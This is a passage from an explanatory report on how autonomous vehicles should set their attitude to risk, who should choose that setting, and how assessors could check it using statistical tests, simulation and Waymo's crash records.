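Thoma concludes that a proxy for low-level agents, such as drivers, should sometimes be risk-averse, perhaps with a setting that users can adjust, while a proxy for high-level agents, such as designers, should be risk-neutral in each choice. The two groups can differ without either being inconsistent, because a driver never faces the designer's choice.

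### One merge and ten thousand

In the slip-road example, with its 1% chance of a collision, the two views quickly give different results. The table applies the same attitude to risk, CVaR at α = 0.1, to the total cost of different numbers of independent merges.

| Merges decided together | Cost of always waiting | Average cost of always merging | Average over the worst tenth | Choice at α = 0.1 |
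|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 | Wait |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 302 | Wait |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | about 1,580 | Merge |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | about 11,800 | Merge |

Two people can agree on α and still disagree about what the car should do, because they apply it to different numbers of decisions. A user who applies it only to the next merge waits, while a fleet manager who applies it to a day's merges across the city tells every car to go. Anyone who reports a preferred α therefore has to say how many decisions it covers.

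A commuter who merges twice a day makes 1,000 merges in about two years, so users can take the fleet's view of dents and delays, which even out over that many merges. The loss from a collision that kills the commuter can't even out, because the commuter makes no later merges. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study problems with this structure, in which a failure or an exhausted budget can end the sequence of actions. They argue that this possibility changes how a rational agent behaves.

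The fleet's view also has a weakness, because Thoma assumes that the cases are independent, but cars that run the same software share its errors. On the slip road discussed earlier, where the true collision rate might be either 0.1% or 9.1%, a fleet manager with α = 0.1 would wait no matter how many merges the fleet faced. Responsibility for many cars is therefore a reason to be neutral about chance, but not about an error that would affect every car at once.

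### Whom the car should act for

Thoma doesn't settle the moral proxy problem, because both answers have drawbacks. One argument for the low-level view is that people reasonably disagree about risk, and a liberal state might prefer to leave such choices to individuals. Users are also closer to the harm. They decide to use the car, may be in danger themselves, and have to live with the memory of a crash, which is a heavy burden if the car did something they would never have done. But under this view, designers knowingly choose worse total outcomes and regulators don't intervene.

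The high-level view fits the facts better, since designers settle thousands of choices at once. It also avoids blaming one owner and excusing another only because one car met the stumbling pedestrian. But under this view, cars would make some choices that thoughtful people reject, and companies or governments would control decisions that individuals used to make. Thoma adds that users and designers can't easily share responsibility, because one of them would be answering for a choice that makes sense only from the other's position.

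The interests of the people who might be hit by road vehicles also support the high-level view. If everyone is equally likely to be the stumbling pedestrian or one of the two people in the other car, each person's chance of being killed is a third lower when cars change lanes. A person either lives or dies, so even a very cautious one who wants to survive has no reason to prefer the higher chance. The driver wants to rule out two deaths at once, but the potential victims don't benefit from that.

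This argument fails if people are not equally likely to be in each position. Someone who walks everywhere gains nothing when cars shift risk from people on the road to people beside it, so deciding whom the car acts for doesn't settle how it should distribute risk.

### Whether the machine should copy its user

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) asks a similar question about AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI, which sells such systems, funded the work. In the paper's first model, a "proxy agent" represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. In the second, the developer sets or tightly limits the risk attitude of an "off-the-shelf tool", and users choose among tools with different track records. The paper compares the second model to a savings company that offers cautious, moderate and aggressive portfolios but none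 made up entirely of shares.

Which model is better depends partly on why people are cautious. Suppose a financial adviser secretly makes a wild bet with a client's retirement savings and wins. If the client was cautious only to have enough money, they have lost nothing, which supports the tool. If the client also objects to being exposed to the gamble, the adviser has done something bad to them despite the profit, which supports the copy.

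A risk-neutral machine would be unlike most of its users. In Holt and Laury's laboratory experiments, which Clatterbuck and colleagues cite in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, 56 to 81% of participants were risk-averse and 13 to 29% were risk-neutral. But it is hard to make a machine that accurately copies a user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues find that people's general self-descriptions and track records are more reliable evidence of that attitude than their choices among lotteries. These data are coarse, so they suggest that sorting users into a few ready-made risk classes may work better than training a system on each person. In driving, it is also hard to tell a small α from a large penalty on collisions.

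Defenders of personal settings reply that imposing a fixed attitude to risk is paternalistic. Thoma points out that this is true only if the choice was rightfully the person's to make. Diners can decide for themselves whether to keep a safe reservation or gamble on a better restaurant, but how much risk to take on the road isn't the driver's choice alone. Even Clatterbuck and colleagues say that an automated car shouldn't copy a driver who speeds and cuts across lanes.

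Responsibility is another argument against the proxy model for driverless taxis. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* contrasts two crashes from 2016, following the philosopher Sven Nyholm. In one, a Tesla driver was supposed to supervise the car and take over if necessary, so it could make sense to hold the driver accountable. In the other, a Google car hit a bus. The analysis assumes that the person inside could not supervise the car, so Google was at least partly responsible. Passengers in a driverless taxi can't supervise the car either, and it would be odd to let them choose the risk when they won't be held responsible for the result.

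### Why a passenger's setting can't cover a pedestrian

A passenger can be extremely cautious about their own risk and still be a serious danger to others. Suppose the car is about to pass a pedestrian who may step into the road. Slowing down carries a loss of 2. Driving on leads to a collision with probability 0.01, which carries a loss of 100 for the pedestrian but only 5 for the passenger, who is shaken and late. If a passenger with α = 0.1 considers only their own losses, the risk of driving on is 5 × 0.01/0.1 = 0.5. This is less than 2, so the car drives on. It would slow down only if the passenger's α were below 0.025.

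The developer could add the pedestrian's cost and let the passenger choose only α. The car then slows down if α is below 0.525. It would slow down for a passenger who picks 0.5 but not for one who picks 0.6, so the pedestrian's safety would depend on who is in the car. The pedestrian can't see the setting, bargain over it or refuse it. *Ethical Risk for AI* (2025) describes people in this position as being at ethical risk, because they depend on someone else's decisions about a system and the decision-maker may fail in its responsibilities to them.

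Passengers might prefer not to have the choice. Thoma reports an argument by Gogoll and Müller that each person may pick a selfish setting even though everyone would prefer all cars to have a more altruistic one. If so, a compulsory setting would give passengers the outcome they prefer.

A compromise would let passengers make the car more cautious but never less. However, extra caution for the passenger can also move risk to other people. Stopped cars have blocked fire crews, and a car that hesitates can cause a rear-end collision.

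### A planner that distributes risk

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) built a planner that works in four steps and calculates a separate risk for everyone nearby.

1. The planner generates many possible trajectories and calculates each person's risk on each of them. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the planner takes the highest value along the trajectory.
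2. It sorts the trajectories into levels of validity. One that exceeds the maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the best level that has any. Normally the cost combines risk, comfort and progress. If no trajectory is fully valid, only risk counts.
4. It carries out the first part of the cheapest trajectory and starts again.

The harm estimate depends mainly on how suddenly the collision changes a person's speed. The lighter party undergoes most of the change. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist undergoes 94% of the change. The estimate uses separate models for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, and it ignores age, sex and other personal characteristics.

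The cost of risk has four parts:

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R.

J_B is the average risk over everyone involved. J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of people. J_M is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1 to moderate its influence. J_R reduces the weight of people responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. The printed equation repeats J_B in its last term, but the text makes clear that J_R belongs there.

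The weights can determine what the car does. Suppose it can pass close to a cyclist or move out towards oncoming traffic, and the greatest possible harm is the same either way.

| Trajectory | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | J_B | J_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Move out | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.0035 | 0.001 |

With equal weights, the car moves out. If w_B is more than six times w_E, it passes close, as a selfish planner would. A maximum acceptable risk of 0.0045 would rule out passing close whatever the weights, as long as another valid trajectory exists. This limit protects the cyclist more dependably than the weights do, because the planner can't exceed it to make the trip quicker.

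The equality term can favour a trajectory that raises one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. If one trajectory gives the passenger a risk of 0.001 and the cyclist 0.003, and another gives them 0.003 each, the second scores better under equal weights. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. A developer could avoid it by giving priority to whoever has the highest risk instead.

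The responsibility term, as printed, has a more serious fault: J_B divides each person's risk by the number of people, but J_R doesn't. With four people present, J_B adds a quarter of a jaywalker's risk to the total cost. If the jaywalker's responsibility is 0.5, J_R subtracts half of that same risk, so the total cost falls as the jaywalker's risk rises. Geisslinger and colleagues say that their planner must never seek to endanger a responsible person without any benefit, so this is probably an omission in the formula. Dividing J_R by the number of people would correct it.

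The researchers tested the ethical planner, without the responsibility term and with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner that considered only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner exposed the car's occupants to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, and other people to much less. Risk fell most for pedestrians and cyclists, though it remained higher than the occupants'. But in the collisions that occurred in simulation, total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under both planners, which the researchers attribute to an imprecise risk model and the small number of collisions.

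Geisslinger and colleagues call for a social consensus among all road users on the weights and the maximum risk, but they also consider it important to let a vehicle's users choose. These aims conflict when a user's choice changes the risk to someone else. Road users could agree on the maximum and on the weights that balance one person's risk against another's, while each vehicle's users choose the weight on comfort.

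### Risk from each road user's position

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that earlier planners calculate risk only from the car's own perspective. A cyclist in a car's blind spot may still see the car clearly, and a collision that dents one vehicle may kill the person in the other. They say that the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues accounts for neither difference. They are right that it ignores differences in what each person can see, but wrong that it ignores differences in severity, because its harm model depends on mass and protection.

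Their own planner can minimise the risk to the car ("egoistic"), the risk to others as the car estimates it from their positions ("altruistic") or the average of the two ("collective"). They ran each version in 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, merges and on a highway, with three levels of uncertainty about how well others could predict the car.

Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner increased the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7% and reduced that of each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. The altruistic planner had the highest total risk cost because it exposed the car to so much danger. In one merge, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and merged behind them when they couldn't. A single α doesn't adjust the car's behavior in this way, because it doesn't depend on whether the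 driver in the next lane has noticed the car.

The percentages measure the quantity that the collective planner was designed to reduce, so some improvement was to be expected. The researchers also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand. The simulated vehicles never reacted to the car, so the simulation omits surprised drivers who brake or swerve, and such drivers are a large part of the reason to consider what others can see. The collective planner also adds up everyone's risk with equal weight, so a large gain for many people can outweigh a large loss for a few.

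### When the total falls but one group loses

Phil Koopman gives an extreme example of that problem in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* Suppose automated cars replaced all human drivers in the United States and road deaths fell from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim was a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that had run a red light. Koopman doesn't expect this to happen, but he argues that few people would call it safe enough, even though it would save 30,000 lives a year. He calls such patterns "risk hot spots".

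A planner can create hot spots without anyone intending it, for instance by spending most of its hourly allowance of risk at crossings.

In a milder example, passengers in driverless taxis face no risk of death, but pedestrian deaths triple from 7,522 (the 2022 figure) to about 22,600 a year. Total deaths still fall by about 17,400. The case for reducing net harm is strong here, because the people who would die each year under a ban matter just as much even though nobody can say in advance who they are. Some advocates conclude that there is a moral duty to deploy the cars.

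How the change affects a person's risk depends on whether they ride as well as walk. If riding and walking were spread evenly across a population of about 333 million, each person's yearly risk of dying on the road would fall from about 120 in a million to 68, which is a good reason to accept the change. For someone who walks as much as the average person but never rides, the risk would rise from 23 in a million to 68. That person would bear more risk so that others could be safer, and the fall in total deaths gives them no reason to agree.

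Koopman proposes that self-driving cars meet several separate requirements instead of a single limit on total harm. They should do no more harm overall than comparable human-driven cars, place no substantially greater risk on any identifiable group, follow the rules of the road, and avoid collisions that a competent commercial driver would avoid. A good result on one requirement can't make up for failure on another. Once a car meets them all, he sees no reason to delay it until it is perfect.

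To apply the requirement about groups, an authority would have to name the groups in advance (children, cyclists and wheelchair users, for example) and decide how large an increase in risk matters. If it tested 100 groups at the usual 5% significance level, about five would seem worse off by chance alone. Advocates of net harm reduction could also reasonably ask for time to fix a problem in one place, for example by slowing the cars near schools, before the authority withdraws a service that is saving lives elsewhere.

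### What people accept and what is acceptable

Many of Koopman's arguments are predictions about headlines and public anger, but public reaction doesn't reliably show whether a policy is good. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Behnam Taebi's distinction between social acceptance and ethical acceptability. A technology's risks may be ethically unacceptable even if the market or a majority accepts the technology, because the people affected may lack information or realistic alternatives. For example, a pedestrian who keeps using a street full of driverless taxis may have no other way to get to work.

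According to the paper, the remaining risk from robots that keep learning after deployment is acceptable only if there are credible limits on the possible harm, a public justification that addresses who bears the risk and who has the power to accept it, and a way to revise the judgement later. Surveys of willingness to ride can't supply that justification because they measure acceptance only among possible passengers.

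Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, says regulators must define what risk is reasonable. A good argument for this is that a manufacturer that chose a more cautious setting than its rivals might lose customers to faster cars. But Mobileye also has an interest in an official definition. A manufacturer whose car met it could defend itself more easily after a crash, and regulators might adopt the formal model of safe driving that three Mobileye researchers (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua) have proposed.

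Geisslinger and colleagues say that model guarantees safety in the sense that the car isn't responsible for any accident. Koopman considers blame the wrong test. If another driver runs a red light and the automated car could have stopped in time but didn't, someone is hurt even though the automated car isn't to blame. A regulator could agree with Mobileye about who should define reasonable risk but choose a stricter definition than one based on blame.

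### Dividing the authority

None of the five candidates has both the knowledge and the standing to decide alone, so several of the works above divide the decision or leave room to divide it.

| Arrangement | Who sets the outer limit | Who chooses within it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu of fixed attitudes, described by Clatterbuck and colleagues | Developer | User | People outside the car have no say |
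| Envelope of permitted behaviour, proposed by van Lier and colleagues | Experts and the people involved in a workplace or institution | User | It is harder to say who belongs to a street than to a hospital |
| Separate requirements, proposed by Koopman | All affected groups | Developer | Someone has to define the groups |
| Public ceiling | Regulator, after public consultation | Designer | The ceiling depends on the planner's own estimates |

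Suppose the regulator sets a public ceiling for the slip road, forbidding any merge with a collision probability above 0.005. With the usual costs, a car that minimises CVaR merges when the collision probability is below 0.02α, which is 0.02 at α = 1, 0.008 at α = 0.4 and 0.002 at α = 0.1. The ceiling therefore makes the car behave the same way at every α above 0.25. Below 0.25, the designer's choice of α still matters, but it can only make the car more careful than the ceiling requires. The public decides how much danger other drivers may face in a merge, and the designer, who knows how often the car gets stuck, decides how far below that limit to stay.

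The regulator would also have to limit needless stopping, because a car that never merges would meet the ceiling. A ceiling on each merge also doesn't limit the number of merges. If driverless taxis add to the traffic instead of replacing other cars, people on that road face more merges, each within the limit. Koopman prefers to count harm per head of population for a similar reason. To protect the people beside the road, the regulator would need a limit on their yearly exposure as well as on each manoeuvre.

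## How an assessor could check that a setting is adequate

A ceiling on collision risk protects people only if someone outside the company can check that the cars stay below it. Counting deaths is the most direct check, but deaths are so rare that a fleet can drive for years without producing much evidence of whether it meets the ceiling.

### How much driving a death rate needs

If a fleet's true rate of fatal crashes is A per hour, the probability of driving T hours without one is exp(−AT). An assessor who wants confidence c that the rate is below A needs this probability to be no more than 1 − c, so the fleet has to drive

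T = −ln(1 − c) / A

hours without a fatal crash. For A = 10⁻⁷ and c = 0.95, that is about 3 × 10⁷ hours, or 1.5 billion km at 50 km/h. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would need about five and a half years.

A good fleet can easily fail this test. A fleet with half the permitted rate of fatal crashes has a 78% chance of at least one during the test, and a fleet with a tenth of the permitted rate still has a 26% chance. After a failure, the developer can't keep driving until the numbers look better. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that extending the test gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. A test designed from the start to allow one fatal crash takes 4.7 × 10⁷ hours.

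Lowering the confidence level shortens the test without making the car safer. Betschinske and colleagues report that an example in ISO 21448 uses 67% confidence, and that raising it to 99% multiplies the distance by 4.6. That factor matches an increase from 63%, so the 67% is probably a mistake. At 63% confidence, the fleet needs only 10⁷ hours of testing.

### The same limit in simulation

A simulator can produce far more driving than road testing, but when the tail fraction is small, few of the runs count towards the CVaR estimate. With 10,000 runs and α = 0.001, the estimate is the average of the ten worst outcomes.

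Suppose a collision counts as a loss of 100, every other outcome counts as 0, and five of the 10,000 runs end in a collision. The estimated CVaR is then 50. But at 95% confidence, five collisions are consistent with a true probability between 1.6 and 11.7 in 10,000, so the true CVaR could be anything from 16 to the maximum of 100. If no runs end in a collision, the estimate is 0, but the true value could still be 30.

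A general bound follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result in statistics. With n independent runs, it says that the observed share of outcomes below any given cost differs from the true share by at most

ε = √(ln(2/p) / 2n),

for all costs at once, except with probability p. If costs lie between 0 and K, putting this into the formula for CVaR gives an error of at most Kε/α. The table uses n = 10,000 and p = 0.05, for which ε is 0.0136.

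| α | Largest error in estimated CVaR |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14K |
| 0.05 | 0.27K |
| 0.01 | 1.4K |
| 0.001 | 13.6K |

The bounds in the last two rows are useless because no error can exceed K. Reducing the bound to 0.1K at α = 0.001 would take 184 million runs. The bound is loose, but the exact calculation for five collisions also left a very wide range. If costs have no maximum, the bound doesn't apply.

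Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed. The developer simulates difficult merges more often than they occur, then gives those results less weight to correct for this. Betschinske and colleagues warn that choosing which situations to oversample becomes hard when many parameters describe a situation. More runs also don't correct errors in the simulator.

### Three ways to estimate residual risk

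Ciuffo and colleagues describe three approaches that EU authorities could accept, and allow manufacturers to combine them or use others.

| Approach | What goes in | What comes out | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted scenario sampling | Scenarios, their frequencies, and models of limitations such as sensor noise | Estimated rate and severity of collisions | The scenarios and models are accurate and complete enough |
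| Replay of whole trips | Recorded trips and one version of the software | Collisions that this version would have had | Recorded traffic is a fair guide to how people would have reacted (an inference) |
| Decomposition of failure rates | Counts of individual failures in road tests | Estimated rate of the failures occurring together | The failures are sufficiently independent |

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) gives the calculation behind the first approach. For each scenario, the assessor multiplies how often it occurs by the probability of a crash and the severity of that crash, then adds up the results. For example, leaving severity aside, if a car makes five easy merges an hour, each with a collision probability of 10⁻⁷, and one difficult merge every 100 hours, with a probability of 10⁻⁴, the total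 is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ collisions an hour. Two-thirds of that comes from the difficult merges. If difficult merges are five times as common as the developer thought, the total rises to 5.5 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate also leaves out any scenario that nobody thought of, however dangerous.

Replay avoids some of that guesswork because the trips happened. Ciuffo and colleagues also suggest searching the replays for near-failures and adding variations of them to the scenario tests. Replay is much less convincing for a change in the risk setting. Suppose the recorded car waited at the slip road with α = 0.4, and the developer replays the trip with α = 0.6. The car now pulls out, but the driver behind it is only a recording and drives on as if the lane were empty. A real driver might have braked, or swerved into somebody else.

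According to Betschinske and colleagues, replay can replace new test driving when only the software changes and the developer has validated the replay. New sensors generally require new test driving.

### A decomposition and how it fails

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if its camera and its radar both miss them, and the developer wants this to happen in at most one encounter in 100 million. Showing that directly, with 95% confidence, takes 300 million encounters without a joint miss.

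If the sensors fail independently, each can miss up to one pedestrian in 10,000 and the pair will still meet the 10⁻⁸ limit, since 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. The developer can establish each sensor's limit with 97.5% confidence, which gives at least 95% confidence that both hold. This takes about 37,000 encounters without a miss by either sensor, about 8,000 times fewer than testing the pair directly against the 10⁻⁸ limit.

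But heavy rain can blind both sensors at once. The table assumes that each sensor misses exactly one pedestrian in 10,000, while the share of misses with such a common cause varies from case to case.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Joint misses |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | about 1 in 1 million |
| 10% | about 1 in 100,000 |

If only 1% of misses have a common cause, the result is a hundred times worse, and 37,000 encounters would almost certainly not reveal it. Ruling out a common cause by counting alone would take the original 300 million encounters. The developer therefore needs an engineering argument that the sensors don't share causes of failure, or a statistical model that includes the dependence. Betschinske and colleagues say that both require detailed knowledge of the system's design, so an assessor who sees only the finished car can't check them.

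A developer can also break the harm down into the events that lead to it. Suppose unnecessary emergency braking is allowed to cause at most 10⁻⁷ injuries an hour. If another car is close behind in 10% of cases, its driver fails to stop in 10% of those, and 10% of the resulting collisions injure someone, the car is allowed to brake unnecessarily 10⁻⁴ times an hour. Checking the braking rate takes 30,000 hours of testing, while checking the injury rate directly would take 30 million. But the percentages may depend on the system being tested. For example, a more cautious planner may brake more often in dense traffic, where another car is usually close behind.

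### Other ways to reduce test driving

Betschinske and colleagues assess ten ways to reduce test driving, including those above, and conclude that none can fully replace road testing, though they describe their ratings of each method as subjective. They worked at the Technical University of Darmstadt with funding from Continental, a car-parts supplier that would benefit from shorter tests.

In a Bayesian analysis, an assumption alone can reduce the amount of testing required. The analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what the assessor believes before the test. With a flat prior, the fleet still needs 3 × 10⁷ hours. With Jeffreys' prior, a common choice that gives more weight to rates near zero, it needs 1.9 × 10⁷ hours. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to include earlier knowledge.

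Sequential testing lets the developer check the results repeatedly and continue testing after a failure, under rules fixed in advance. At 99% confidence, the shortest possible sequential test is shorter than the ordinary test only if the developer accepts more than about a 92% chance that a good system will fail the test.

Extreme value analysis is more promising for risk settings. The assessor measures how close the car comes to other road users, fits a curve to the closest approaches and extrapolates to estimate how often collisions would happen. Earlier studies of ordinary driving used much less data and still got estimates consistent with accident statistics, but the estimates depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness. Near misses are common enough to show the effect of a developer changing α, while deaths are too rare.

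### Waymo's account of its own approval process

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues propose twelve criteria based on how Waymo approves new versions of its system. They all worked at Waymo, so this is a developer's account.

Six of the criteria concern driving behaviour alone:

- avoiding collisions in conflicts that other people start, compared with a reference driver;
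- predicted collision rates by severity, compared with human rates;
- improper stops, strandings and slow driving;
- compliance with traffic rules;
- behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users;
- scenarios in which a crash could cause severe injuries.

The other six cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, checks of technical requirements, software faults, risk management and monitoring in the field. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation. A committee of senior managers recommends whether to approve the version, and a safety board decides.

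Together, the collision and stopping criteria could keep the risk setting from being too high or too low, since a planner that takes too much risk would tend to fail on collisions and an overly cautious one would tend to fail on stopping. This is an inference, because none of the twelve criteria mentions a risk measure or its setting. Favarò and colleagues also don't give targets for the criteria. They argue that industry and regulators should first settle which measures to use and then agree on minimum levels. Until that happens, an outsider can't tell how hard the criteria are to meet.

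Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can currently combine all the sources of risk into one number, so the board makes its final judgement by weighing the results qualitatively. This is reasonable for such different kinds of evidence, but it makes the decision hard for outsiders to reproduce.

### What the crash records show

Waymo's *Safety Impact* data cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The table compares Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The figures in the first two rows are calculated from the published differences.

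| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Front-to-rear crash with injury | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Chance can't plausibly explain the difference in the first row, because even the upper end of the 95% range for three crashes, about nine, is far below 58. Front-to-rear crashes have improved much less and make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes. Unexpected braking could be one reason, but the totals don't show which vehicle hit the other or why.

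The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. IIHS researchers had to judge which crashes a human driver would have reported, and they relied on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

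Without mileage data, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types at every company that reports to the federal government. This comparison can't measure crash rates, because a company's mix would look the same if it had twice as many crashes of every type.

Insurance claims give another comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo vehicles. The study found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. The insurer Swiss Re led the study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent.

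None of these comparisons directly tests the legal standard of a careful and competent driver. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo explains that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. But a 95% reduction in serious crashes is large enough that Waymo's rate could still be lower than that of sober, attentive drivers, even if they are much safer than average.

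### What remains unsettled about deaths

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to reach a statistically significant result for fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) says the American death rate has been about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, which would mean 3.0 to 3.8 deaths over Waymo's mileage. Waymo's record would be only just distinguishable from the national rate if it included no deaths, and indistinguishable if it included one. The national rate also includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

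At an average of 20 miles per hour, Waymo's mileage amounts to about 13.6 million hours of driving. This is less than half the hours needed to show a rate below the EU's indicative 10⁻⁷ per hour, again assuming no fatal crashes.

Results for individual cities rest on even less data. Waymo estimated that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 serious or fatal crashes over the 5.4 million miles it had driven in Atlanta. Such a driver would have about a 30% chance of having none, so the absence of these crashes there would be weak evidence of safety.

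Simulation helps an assessor a little. Waymo tested its system in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But an assessor can't use reconstructions of human drivers' crashes to find a new kind of fatal crash that only an automated car would cause.

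### Why a good record doesn't prove the setting right

Suppose two driverless cars merge from the same slip road. The first has a bold setting and accepts gaps with an average collision probability of 0.002, but its sensors and emergency brake prevent 999 of every 1,000 collisions that would otherwise occur. The second has a more cautious setting and accepts gaps with an average probability of 0.001, but its weaker protections prevent only 99 of every 100. The first car therefore averages 2 collisions per million merges, and the second averages 10.

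An assessor who saw only those results would prefer the bold car's setting, although that setting would make the second car even more dangerous. Perception, speed limits, seat belts, remote assistance and the choice of roads all affect the crash record in this way. Waymo says its cars are designed to avoid the main causes of fatal crashes, including speeding and distracted driving. Those advantages would remain at many values of α. A car with a good crash record may also be too cautious.

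Waymo's figures are also limited because they mostly combine all the software versions it has used. If the planner's setting changed between versions, the record covers more than one setting. A bad record would be equally hard to interpret, because the cause could be a faulty camera rather than the planner's setting.

### Evidence about the setting itself

Some published requirements come close to calling for evidence about the setting. One is the *Computer-Driven Vehicle (CDV) Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), a list of 34 questions for regulators from the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group. It includes separate questions on whether a company has disclosed the risks it considers acceptable for occupants and for everyone else. The table lists evidence that would be relevant to the setting and separates what the sources call for from what is inferred.

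| Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|
| The risk measure, its formula and its units | Ciuffo and colleagues call for a description of control strategies; naming the measure is an inference from the conflicting conventions in research papers |
| The reason for the value | Center for Auto Safety asks about accepted risks; applying this to α, δ or θ is an inference |
| Results at neighbouring values | Inference from the sweeps in robotics research |
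| Nominal and achieved rates | Favarò and colleagues compare performance after release with predictions; comparing δ with its achieved rate is an inference |
| Results by road-user group | Favarò and colleagues assess vulnerable road users separately |
| Limits on adaptation | Ciuffo and colleagues cover the description of continuous learning; limits on α are an inference |
| Triggers for review | Op den Camp and de Gelder call for monitoring after software updates; the triggers proposed below are inferences |

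The developer could state the first item in a few lines. Trade secrets needn't prevent this, because the EU procedure lets manufacturers retain confidential material if they open it for inspection.

An assessor can then check on a test track whether the car uses the declared setting. The developer predicts which gaps the car will accept, and the assessor presents gaps on both sides of the limit. If the car takes one it should refuse, either the declaration or the software is wrong. The test doesn't show whether the limit is low enough. That depends on the reason for the value, which could be a safety target, a public ceiling or a choice from a sweep of possible values, and the assessor should be able to follow the steps from that reason to the number.

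The developer could run the same simulated situations at half and at twice the chosen α. Everything else in the car stays the same, so comparing the results isolates the effect of the setting. Using identical situations also reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose one setting causes one collision per 10,000 merges, another causes two, and every collision under the first also happens under the second. Running the same 79,000 or so merges at each setting would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With unrelated situations, each setting would need roughly 235,000 merges for the same chance. If doubling α doubles collisions and saves two seconds a trip, the developer has to justify that trade-off.

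To compare nominal with achieved rates, the assessor can group merges by the collision probability that the planner predicted. If 100,000 merges had a predicted probability of 0.001 each, there should be about 100 cases in which the accepted plan would have led to a collision without later braking or steering. If there are 300, the achieved rate is three times the nominal one. The assessor needs a simulator to determine what would have happened without the later correction, so the simulator needs validation too. Op den Camp and de Gelder call for validation of every tool that supplies evidence for a safety case.

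Data on each group of road users will often be sparse. Waymo had seven pedestrian crashes with injuries in 271 million miles, too few to draw many conclusions about children or wheelchair users separately. The assessor could ask for results from simulated encounters with each group, and for the smallest distances the cars kept from them in real encounters.

### Approving a setting that adapts

When a car changes α as it drives, approving one value is not enough. The following conditions are inferences from how adaptive planners work.

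The developer should declare the smallest and largest α the car can use, and the software should enforce both limits. Tests at the largest value show how the car behaves if the rule fails to lower α in danger, and tests at the smallest show whether the car gets stuck. Safe results at both values don't show that changing between them is safe. Suppose the car starts to merge at α = 0.6, detects something unfamiliar halfway, and drops to 0.4. It may then stop partly in the lane, which it wouldn't have done at either fixed setting. The assessor should therefore test sudden changes in α during a manoeuvre, and check what the car does if the signal used to adjust α freezes or disappears.

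A rule that learns from experience needs a further limit, because the car may behave differently a month after an authority approves it. The authority could approve a fixed set of policies and let the car choose among them, as the four-legged robot does on different ground. Any new policy, or any new reward for choosing among them, would then need its own review.

### Monitoring after release

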